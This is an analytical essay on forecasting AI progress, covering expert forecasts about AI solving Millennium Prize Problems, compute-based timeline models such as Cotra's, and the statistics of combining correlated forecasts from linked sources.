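In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven by 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts.

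| Experts | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Most confident quarter | | 50% or more | 81% or more |
| Least confident quarter | | 10% or less | 30% or less |

AI solved two of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems within fifteen months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations that describe the motion of fluids. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and that the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as experts on the subject. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model, Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of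 prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

As a forecast about mathematics, the panel's answer was too slow. This one miss does not prove the experts badly calibrated, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. It matters more because the median forecast seems to allow so little for AI. People had solved one problem in 25 years, a rate of about 4% a year. Applied from the date of the survey, that rate gives a 9% chance of another solution by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The experts' first two figures are almost the same, though perhaps few of them did this calculation. Their forecast was clearly above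 the historical rate only for 2040.

In their written reasons, experts with low forecasts often pointed to the slow historical record, or argued that these problems require new concepts that language models cannot produce. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Many with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January of that year that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. They also noted that mathematics has clear structure and that a computer can verify an answer. DeepMind's rival OpenAI solved one first, about two months after the date Hassabis gave. Although Hassabis had a product to promote, his prediction was much more accurate than that of the Clay Institute's president, the leading authority on the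 prizes.

The result should make the experts who expected fast progress more credible. The most confident quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and the least confident quarter at most 10%, so the solutions favour the former by at least five to one, if the question is about the mathematics. That advantage shouldn't carry over in full to forecasts of the full automation of labour, because proofs can be checked automatically and a surgeon's work can't. Subtracting a fixed number of years from every expert forecast wouldn't correct the errors either, because some experts expected progress in mathematics to be too slow, while others in the same profession expected too much growth in training compute, with doublings continuing every 3.5 months.

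Grace and colleagues included a similar task in 2023, and it was one of the few for which the combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance within ten years. They counted a task as feasible once a well-funded laboratory could do it in less than a year of trying. AI met that standard in three years or less, since nobody had to accept or reward the solution.

The panel's question is harder to score because it has a formal rule. It resolves as "yes" if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution, and "no" otherwise. For assisted solutions, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

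The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled". On 4 December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomed the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It added that "rigorous human understanding" was still to come, and defended the "unhurried" process for awarding prizes. Read literally, the rule requires a credible report of a solution, not a prize, so these statements may be enough for a "yes" by 2027.

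At least one well-placed forecaster read the question differently. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the panel study, takes "solved" to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute has formally accepted a solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. He therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but his 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040 were well above the median expert's forecasts. Other participants also mentioned the two-year wait, so some of the low forecasts for 2027 reflected the institute's procedures and are weak evidence of what people expected of AI.

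The panel scores probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Forecast for 2027 | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

Under the literal reading, Mayland does worse than the median expert, although he expected AI to solve one of the problems sooner than the experts did. That reading also makes the experts' 10% look slightly too high, when it was far too low as a forecast of the mathematics. Under his own reading, Mayland does better. The literal reading could distort the results for the 2030 deadline in the same way. The only prize awarded so far came more than seven years after the solution was published, and seven years from the Riemann proof is late 2033.

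## Is computing power the right thing to model?

Forecasters can in principle agree on how many calculations went into training an AI system, even if they disagree about whether it has "solved" a famous problem. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the source of the chart in the 2018 survey, argues for tracking compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", whereas the other two drivers of AI progress, better algorithms and more data, are hard to track. But compute can be easy to measure without being the main cause of progress.

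In a compute-based model, almost every factor affects AI progress through compute. Investment and better chips give developers more of it, and better algorithms reduce how much they need. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* lists compute as just one possible indicator, alongside talent, investment, economic impact and benchmark performance. How to find out which of these are informative is one of its research questions. Sarma and colleagues call compute necessary but not sufficient. A modeller could accept that and still believe that compute is currently the main limit on AI progress. The dispute is about how well a forecaster could predict AI's abilities from the amount of compute developers will have.

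### From lower error to useful work

Scaling laws make compute attractive to forecasters. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and loss falls along a regular curve as training compute grows. But *Forecasting AI Progress* warns that researchers don't understand well what a given loss implies for performance on future tasks, or how it relates to human performance. Scores on individual tasks often change much less smoothly than loss does.

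Smooth progress can look sudden to someone who counts only completed tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. If more compute raises a model's accuracy on each step from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. Sarma and colleagues describe research by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that found something similar in real models. Apparent jumps in ability became smooth improvements when the researchers used a finer score than right or wrong.

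This finding helps the modellers, because smooth progress is easier to forecast, but they can't use it to locate the threshold. To predict when AI could do a whole job, they would also need to know how many steps the job has and how reliable each must be, and they can't work out either from the loss.

Broader measures of ability leave a similar gap between scores and performance on real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the organisation's own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

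### What researchers expected from more compute

In the 2018 survey reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, AI researchers gave the 3.5-month doubling on OpenAI's chart a more than 75% chance of lasting ten years. They also estimated the chance of it lasting five years, which must be at least as high.

Some arithmetic would have cast doubt on that answer. Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows almost elevenfold a year. If a dollar bought 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, the cost of the largest training run would have to rise about sevenfold a year. If that run cost $1 million in 2018, its counterpart would cost $20 billion in 2023 and nearly $400 trillion in 2028, several times the annual output of the world economy. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and considered what would happen if it continued. His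 post is dated 10 July, the day the Stockholm conferences began.

Growth has been slower since then. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Developers have managed this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, because the performance a dollar buys has grown by only 49% a year since 2023.

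The survey also asked how much AI progress would speed up if all researchers had unlimited compute. Just over half of the respondents (51.2%) expected progress to at least double in speed. The researchers interpreted the answers as broad agreement that compute helps. But nearly half of the respondents expected a smaller increase, which is hard to reconcile with compute-based models. In those models, unlimited compute would remove most of the wait, because a developer could immediately use even the amount in Cotra's evolution anchor. Many respondents apparently thought that a shortage of ideas, data or something else would soon limit progress.

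The two questions concern different kinds of access to compute. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* points out that OpenAI's chart covers only the best-resourced projects. Those are the right projects to measure if progress depends on what the richest team can do. If progress depends more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher, the chart is of little use for forecasting it. The survey's question about unlimited compute for everyone is closer to this second view.

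### How far an error moves the date

Nobody knows how much compute advanced AI needs, but the effect of a wrong estimate on the date is easy to calculate. If the compute that developers can afford grows by a factor *g* each year, and the system needs *k* times more than the forecaster thought, then

delay in years = log *k* / log *g*.

Faster growth makes the same error less important. The table counts improvements in algorithms as extra compute in its first row only.

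| Growth per year | What would produce it | Delay from a tenfold error | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | Compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient | 0.9 years | 5 years |
| 4.5-fold | Compute alone, at close to its recent rate | 1.5 years | 9 years |
| 2.5-fold | Compute grows only as fast as sales of AI chips | 2.5 years | 15 years |
| 1.4-fold | Spending stays flat and chips improve slightly more slowly than now | 7 years | 41 years |

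At 4.5-fold annual growth, shifting the dates from Cotra's model by 20 years would take an error of more than ten trillionfold in the biological estimates. Sarma and colleagues write that modest changes in those estimates can shift the dates by decades, which is wrong at that growth rate for any ordinary meaning of "modest". At 1.4-fold annual growth, an error of about 800-fold would be enough to shift them by 20 years.

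Cotra's own inputs from 2020 lie between these cases. They imply that compute and algorithms together improve about 2.5-fold a year until the early 2040s, when spending would reach its ceiling of 1% of GDP. During that period, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about two and a half years. After that, only chips and algorithms improve much, and the same error moves the date by about four years.

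The estimate for the brain has a larger effect because it enters Cotra's formula twice. A model that performs ten times as many calculations per second will usually also have more parameters, and so need more training data. If the number of parameters also rises tenfold and the exponent *α* is close to 1, a tenfold error about the brain becomes a hundredfold error in the training requirement. Estimates of the brain's computing power span several orders of magnitude, so a hundredfold error is possible. That would become a ten-thousandfold error in the training requirement and move a date in the 2050s by about 17 years. RAND's warning is therefore reasonable for large errors about the brain in the slow-growth part of Cotra's forecast, but not for small errors or for a period of fast growth.

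The growth rate matters more. As the last column shows, the same millionfold gap could take either 5 or 41 years to close. Recalculations of compute-based forecasts moved the median from the 2050s to about 2030 because algorithms had improved much faster than Cotra assumed, not because anyone had measured the brain better.

Growth will probably not stay constant either. Epoch AI thinks that within a few years the leading laboratories' compute may grow only about as fast as chip production, a limit Wiblin also described. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

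If growth in compute slows, underestimating the compute required would throw a forecast off by more years than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose the compute developers can afford grows 4.5-fold a year for four years, then 1.4-fold a year once spending stops rising. They could afford 100 times today's compute after 3.1 years, 1,000 times after 6.7 years and 10,000 times after 13.5 years. A forecaster who estimates that 1,000 times today's compute is required will be wrong by less than four years if the true requirement is 100 times, but by almost seven if it is 10,000 times.

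### Criticisms and replies

RAND's more basic criticism is that Cotra assumed a link between brain-equivalent compute and general ability without demonstrating it. Changing a number in the model cannot answer that criticism. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had earlier relied on a similar link, expecting human-level AI to follow once ordinary hardware matched the brain's theoretical capacity. Sarma and colleagues conclude from later analyses that algorithms, data and training methods appear to matter independently of hardware.

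The modellers' main reply is that their date is only a "soft upper bound". This is a good answer to critics who expect a cleverer method to succeed sooner, but not to those who think a huge model trained by today's methods would still lack some essential ability. Those critics don't accept that the date is an upper bound.

Another reply is to forecast without estimates of the brain's computation. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, introduced in 2023, uses scaling laws to put an upper limit on the compute that transformative AI requires. Sarma and colleagues report that its median was around 2033 as of March 2026. This approach avoids having to estimate how many calculations a neuron performs, but it depends more heavily on the relationship between a model's loss and what the model can do. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes that relationship as poorly understood.

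Data could also limit progress. The RAND report cites an estimate that sometime between 2026 and 2032, language models will have used up the available high-quality public text written by people. Text generated by AI might replace it, but it's unclear whether it can do so fully. If it can't, more compute would bring smaller gains than past scaling laws suggest. Improvements in algorithms are also hard to forecast, because companies keep many of them secret.

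Sarma and colleagues also complain that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either Cotra's model or Davidson's 2023 framework. People have put their own numbers into Cotra's model, as described earlier, and the RAND report acknowledges thoughtful critiques of its central assumptions. But changing the inputs tests only how sensitive the result is to them, and would not uncover a coding error or a missing step. Another problem with Davidson's framework is that its results depend mostly on how much AI research AI can automate and how quickly, which are about as uncertain as the brain estimates.

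The best defence of Cotra's model is its record. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective finds that she was mostly right where contemporaries challenged her assumptions, and that she correctly expected larger models to keep improving. It also considers her date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Because Cotra wrote down her assumptions, people could find the one that failed. But the forecast was still off by about two decades, even though most of the assumptions were right.

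### Where recent gains came from

The growth rates in the first row of the table show roughly how much compute and algorithms each contribute to growth in effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold. Measured in doublings, compute contributes 59% of that growth and algorithms 41%. If algorithms had improved by only 30% a year, as Cotra expected, their share would have been 14%.

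Compute and algorithms are less separate than this division suggests. Researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms, so a shortage of chips could slow progress in both. The measurements are also weak. In a November 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the debate over whether better software could set off an explosive rise in AI's abilities rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They also argue that experiments would be the best way to improve the evidence.

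Since September 2024, developers have also had a third way to improve results. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more compute per question. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. An April 2026 study by Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models.

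Training compute alone does not explain this acceleration. Epoch AI gives a single growth rate for training compute since 2020, but the index began to rise faster in 2024. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the compute that reasoning models use while answering, because developers also train these models differently and the index doesn't separate the two causes. Epoch AI still describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", but its figures support this better for the years before reasoning models than for the years since.

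The importance of running models also weakens the argument that compute has a convenient fixed unit. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its calculation speed. Measuring growth by calculations alone would have put the capacity to run agents at a little over half of Epoch AI's estimate.

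Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from how well models handle unfamiliar tasks after training runs that cost $10 billion or more. They estimate that the largest runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, they will reach $10 billion in under two years from $1 billion, or in just under four from $100 million. Those models will also have better algorithms and more compute for answering, so good results on unfamiliar tasks would not show that training compute was the reason, but poor results would show that all three together had not been enough.

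## Are the two literatures independent, and how should their forecasts be combined?

Surveys and compute-based models have different weaknesses, so a date that both supported would be more convincing than a date from only one. The agreement would mean more if the forecasters worked from separate information. If they read the same reports and consulted the same people, the second forecast may add little evidence to the first.

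Four reviews have examined AI forecasting as a whole.

| Review | Authors | Funding | Material | Weighting | Conclusion on dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2021 | Five university researchers | The 2020 preprint credits the AI Safety Research Program and names no funder | Answers from 15 experts, plus journal papers and online work | Experts' scores from 1 to 5 | None |
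| Epoch AI, 2023 | Epoch AI staff | Open Philanthropy | Ten forecasts with detailed explanations | Average of eight staff members' weights | Medians of 2089 (models) and 2045 (judgement) |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | Benjamin Todd | Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor | Forecasts from five groups of experts | "Some weight" on every group, without numbers | AGI before 2030 is "a realistic possibility" |
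| Sarma and colleagues, 2026 | Four RAND researchers, using text drafted by language models | RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts | Mostly work published outside journals | Ratings of high, medium or low | No single date, but forecasts have moved earlier |

The agenda comes from technology forecasting, while Epoch AI and 80,000 Hours belong to the philanthropic side. RAND is harder to place, because it has a long history in forecasting but its report mainly reviews the philanthropic work. Neither the agenda nor the later Delphi panels give a date, so they can't confirm or contradict a compute-based forecast. The journal literature gets its dates mostly from surveys of AI researchers.

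### People, money and sources

The agenda's main tie to the philanthropic work is its panel. Most members came from the online AI safety community where Gruetzemacher and colleagues announced the draft. The researchers planned to give that community about a month to comment before submitting the paper to a journal. *Forecasting AI Progress* also thanks Tamay Besiroglu, who later worked at Epoch AI, for comments on a draft, and cites three reports from Open Philanthropy's website. The researchers conceded that volunteers might differ from the experts who declined, but argued that the panel still represented "a significant fraction of the relevant research community". This is a reasonable defence of a research agenda, but it also means that the panel did not provide an outside opinion.

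The other reviews are linked through a shared funder, Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2022, seven months before Epoch's review came out, and another $7.1 million in the first four months of 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists more than £20 million from Open Philanthropy since 2017, while the next largest donor gave between £1 million and £2 million.

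The funder, Open Philanthropy, also employed Cotra, Davidson and Karnofsky, who wrote four of the ten forecasts that Epoch AI reviewed. Together, these four received 78% of the weight among the models and 29% among the judgment-based forecasts.

RAND has much broader support. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, American federal agencies provided about 71% of its $470 million revenue in the 2025 financial year, and foundations and other donors provided about 19%. The donors included a charitable trust acting on Coefficient Giving's recommendation and Jaan Tallinn, who has also given to Epoch AI and 80,000 Hours.

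But the centre behind the forecasting report is less typical of RAND, which describes much of the centre's research as independently initiated and supported by donors. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a separate $6 million gift, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, assigned to the centre. The public lists do not link any particular donation to the forecasting report.

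Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback. They also thank Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to change the economy slowly, so their advisers did not all hold the same view. Asking Cotra to check a description of her own model should make it more accurate, but does not replace the independent testing they recommend. They call the researchers behind such models "some of the deepest thinkers on these questions".

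The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, helped fund the first phase of The Millennium Project's study, but that phase included no questions about dates.

### Do shared people make shared errors?

These connections do not prove that the forecasts are wrong in the same way. Two forecasts are statistically independent if knowing the error in one doesn't help you predict the error in the other. People with the same employer can make unrelated mistakes, and any of them can make the same mistake as a stranger.

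The methods are likely to fail in different ways. A survey can go wrong because respondents misread a question, while a compute-based model can go wrong because algorithms improve faster than the modeller assumed. Neither mistake causes the other. Sharing a funder has not made forecasts agree either. Cotra's model and Davidson's outside view both came from Open Philanthropy, but Cotra's model gave about four times the chance of advanced AI by 2050.

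Journals and RAND both have work reviewed before publishing it. Reviewers can catch errors in reasoning and statistics, including errors that members of a small community have stopped noticing. But they can't change who sat on a panel or what its members had read.

Sarma and colleagues also include RAND's statement that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". That answers the worry that a funder might press for a certain conclusion, but it does not address selection. A donor worried about advanced AI may prefer to support researchers who already take the subject seriously. Those researchers could work with complete freedom and still resemble one another more than a random group of economists or computer scientists would.

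Unconnected groups can share errors too. AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had very different backgrounds, but neither group expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as it did. Both groups knew only the AI systems of 2022. Testing for independence therefore requires comparing forecasts with outcomes to see whether their errors match, and few long-range AI forecasts have reached their deadlines. Until more do, links between people and funders give reason to suspect that errors are correlated, but they don't show how strongly.

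### What a correlated forecast is worth

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. It found that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low".

The simplest case shows why. Suppose *k* forecasts are unbiased, each has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

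σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*

With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + 2.4)/5 = 0.68σ². The average of *n* independent forecasts has a variance of σ²/*n*, so averaging these five is equivalent to averaging 1/0.68, or about 1.5, independent ones. If each forecast is typically off by 10 years, the average of these five would typically be off by 8.2 years, compared with 4.5 years if they were independent.

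| Correlation between errors | Worth of 2 forecasts | Worth of 5 | Worth of 20 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors in forecasts of the same kind had a correlation of 0.6, any number of those forecasts together would be less informative than two independent ones. The 0.6 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation between errors in long-range AI forecasts.

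Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. Suppose five experts each base a forecast on ten equally good pieces of evidence, six that all five share and four that nobody else has seen. Any two experts' errors then have a correlation of 0.6, so averaging the five forecasts is again worth about 1.5 independent experts.

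Together, though, the five experts hold 26 different pieces of evidence (the six they share and twenty private ones). Someone who collected all 26 and counted each once would do as well as 2.6 independent experts. Averaging the experts' answers is worse because it counts every shared piece five times. This is a good argument for asking experts for their reasons as well as their dates, as a Delphi facilitator does.

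However, discussion can also make the average forecast less accurate. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) points out that forecasts become dependent when experts exchange information before reporting them. Suppose five experts working alone would each typically miss by 10 years, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.2. After talking, each typically misses by only 8 years, but the correlation rises to 0.6. The typical error of their average grows from 6.0 years to 6.6, even though every expert has improved.

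### When several methods move earlier together

Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. They call these methods independent and conclude that the consistency "strengthens the signal". The strength of that inference depends on how independent the methods are.

Suppose each method's forecast has an 80% chance of moving earlier if AGI is closer than people thought, and a 40% chance if it isn't. One forecast moving earlier therefore doubles the odds that AGI is closer. If three forecasts move earlier independently, the odds rise by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so someone who started at 50% should now be 89% confident that AGI is closer. If all three moved only because of the same news, the odds still only double, and the confidence should be 67%.

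RAND counts some of its evidence twice. To show that forecasts have shifted, Sarma and colleagues cite the survey by Grace and colleagues, Metaculus, and the 80,000 Hours review, but two of the review's five groups come from that same survey and from Metaculus. They add that the shift appears under several definitions, but their figures for HLMI and full automation of labour both come from one series of surveys. RAND also published the "independent European policy assessment" that they cite as reaching a similar conclusion, and they describe it as reviewing the same evidence.

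Sarma and colleagues are more careful about investment. They point out that the companies spending most on AI often make the boldest predictions, so the two may reinforce each other rather than provide independent evidence. They also warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors. They should apply the same caution to their inference from the moving dates.

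Their conclusion about direction is still probably right. Researchers' survey answers shifted after ChatGPT had shown what language models could do, while compute-based forecasts shifted largely because measurements showed algorithms improving faster than Cotra had assumed. These are different kinds of evidence, about what AI can do and what goes into building it, so the shift seems to have more than one independent confirmation, though fewer than there are sources.

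### Equal weights or chosen weights

Someone who averages forecasts must also decide how much weight to give each one. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces the formal answer to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 chose the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. For two independent forecasts, this means weighting each in inverse proportion to its error variance. With more forecasts, or dependent ones, calculating the weights requires the covariances of all their errors.

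These weights are best in theory, but forecasters usually have to estimate the variances and covariances from past errors. A plain average often does as well or better, which researchers call the forecast combination puzzle. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes a study that found "only a very modest case" for unequal weights.

Suppose one forecaster typically misses by 10 years and another by 20, and their errors are independent.

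| Weights | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|
| 80% on the better forecaster | 8.9 years |
| 50% on each | 11.2 years |
| 80% on the worse forecaster | 16.1 years |

Compared with splitting the weight equally, choosing the right forecast reduces the error by 2.3 years, while choosing the wrong one increases it by 4.9. Unequal weights are therefore worthwhile only for someone with a good idea of which forecast is more accurate. Investors often have this knowledge, because they can soon check company analysts' forecasts. *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses* (2025) argues for unequal weights in that setting, where analysts differ in expertise. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) explains that equal weights are best when all errors have the same variance and every pair of errors has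 the same correlation. It describes equal performance as a plausible default assumption when the history of forecasts is short.

Forecasts of transformative AI have no resolved track record, so Epoch AI could not estimate weights from past errors. Its staff instead weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it. Applying their average weights and then equal weights to the same published probabilities shows how much their judgments affected the combined forecast.

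| Chance by 2050 | Staff weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | 29% | 20% |
| Five judgment-based forecasts | 57% | 53% |

Changing the weights barely affects the combined judgment-based forecast, because the individual forecasts were already fairly close together. The model-based forecasts varied much more, so their combined result depends heavily on who sets the weights. It gives a 41% chance by 2050 with the weights of the staff member who trusted Cotra's model most, and 16% with the weights of the one who trusted it least. Epoch AI warned that its combined dates were sensitive to the weights, and even more sensitive to the method of combining the forecasts.

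Equal weighting isn't neutral either, because each approach's share depends on which models are listed. Three of Epoch AI's five models use an outside view, so equal weighting gives that approach 60% of the total. Adding another such model would raise its share. The judgment-based list includes both Metaculus and Samotsvety, whose members were, according to Epoch AI, selected partly for their performance on Metaculus.

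Averaging related forecasts first reduces this problem. If a sixth forecast, equally accurate but independent, is added to the five with a correlation of 0.6, a plain average of all six is worth 2.0 independent forecasts. Averaging the five first, then giving that average and the sixth forecast equal weight, is worth 2.4. The best possible weights would raise this only to 2.5. Grouping takes judgement, but it is easier to tell which forecasters share data and advisers than to tell who will be right about 2050.

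For the same reason, Epoch AI was right to keep its two lists separate. Cotra's personal forecast was an update of her own model, and Karnofsky had drawn on several of the models, so averaging the lists would have counted some of the same reasoning twice.

### Forecasts of different events

Averaging forecasts of different events does not produce a meaningful forecast, whatever the weights. For example, the midpoint between the 2023 survey's dates for HLMI (2047) and full automation of labour (2116) is about 2081, which is not a forecast of either event.

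Even reviewers can find it hard to tell what a forecast was about. 80,000 Hours lists Samotsvety's forecast under Metaculus's four-part definition of AGI, which includes handling physical objects. Epoch AI describes the same forecast's target only as passing a demanding Turing test. A system might pass that test without meeting the four-part definition.

Averaging forecasts is appropriate when they are about the same event and only the wording of the question differs. Grace and colleagues did this when they combined the two ways of asking about HLMI. It is less clear whether HLMI and full automation of labour are the same event. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, put the two questions to different participants, so the answers can't show whether any one person saw them as the same.

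Forecasts of different events can still limit one another. Machines that could do every task (HLMI) could also do 90% of tasks, so HLMI can't arrive before the 90% level. Anyone who accepts a 30% chance of reaching the 90% level by 2040 must therefore give HLMI a chance of 30% or less by then.

Other forecasts need converting before they can be compared. Comparing a capability date with an economic one means allowing for the delay between them, and the expert panel's conditional date for AGI has to be converted to an unconditional median, as calculated earlier.

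The forecasts should also have been made at about the same time. In the 80,000 Hours review, superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by a date 20 years later than Metaculus users did. But the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT was released, and the Metaculus users answered in January 2025, so much of that gap might have closed if the superforecasters had answered again.
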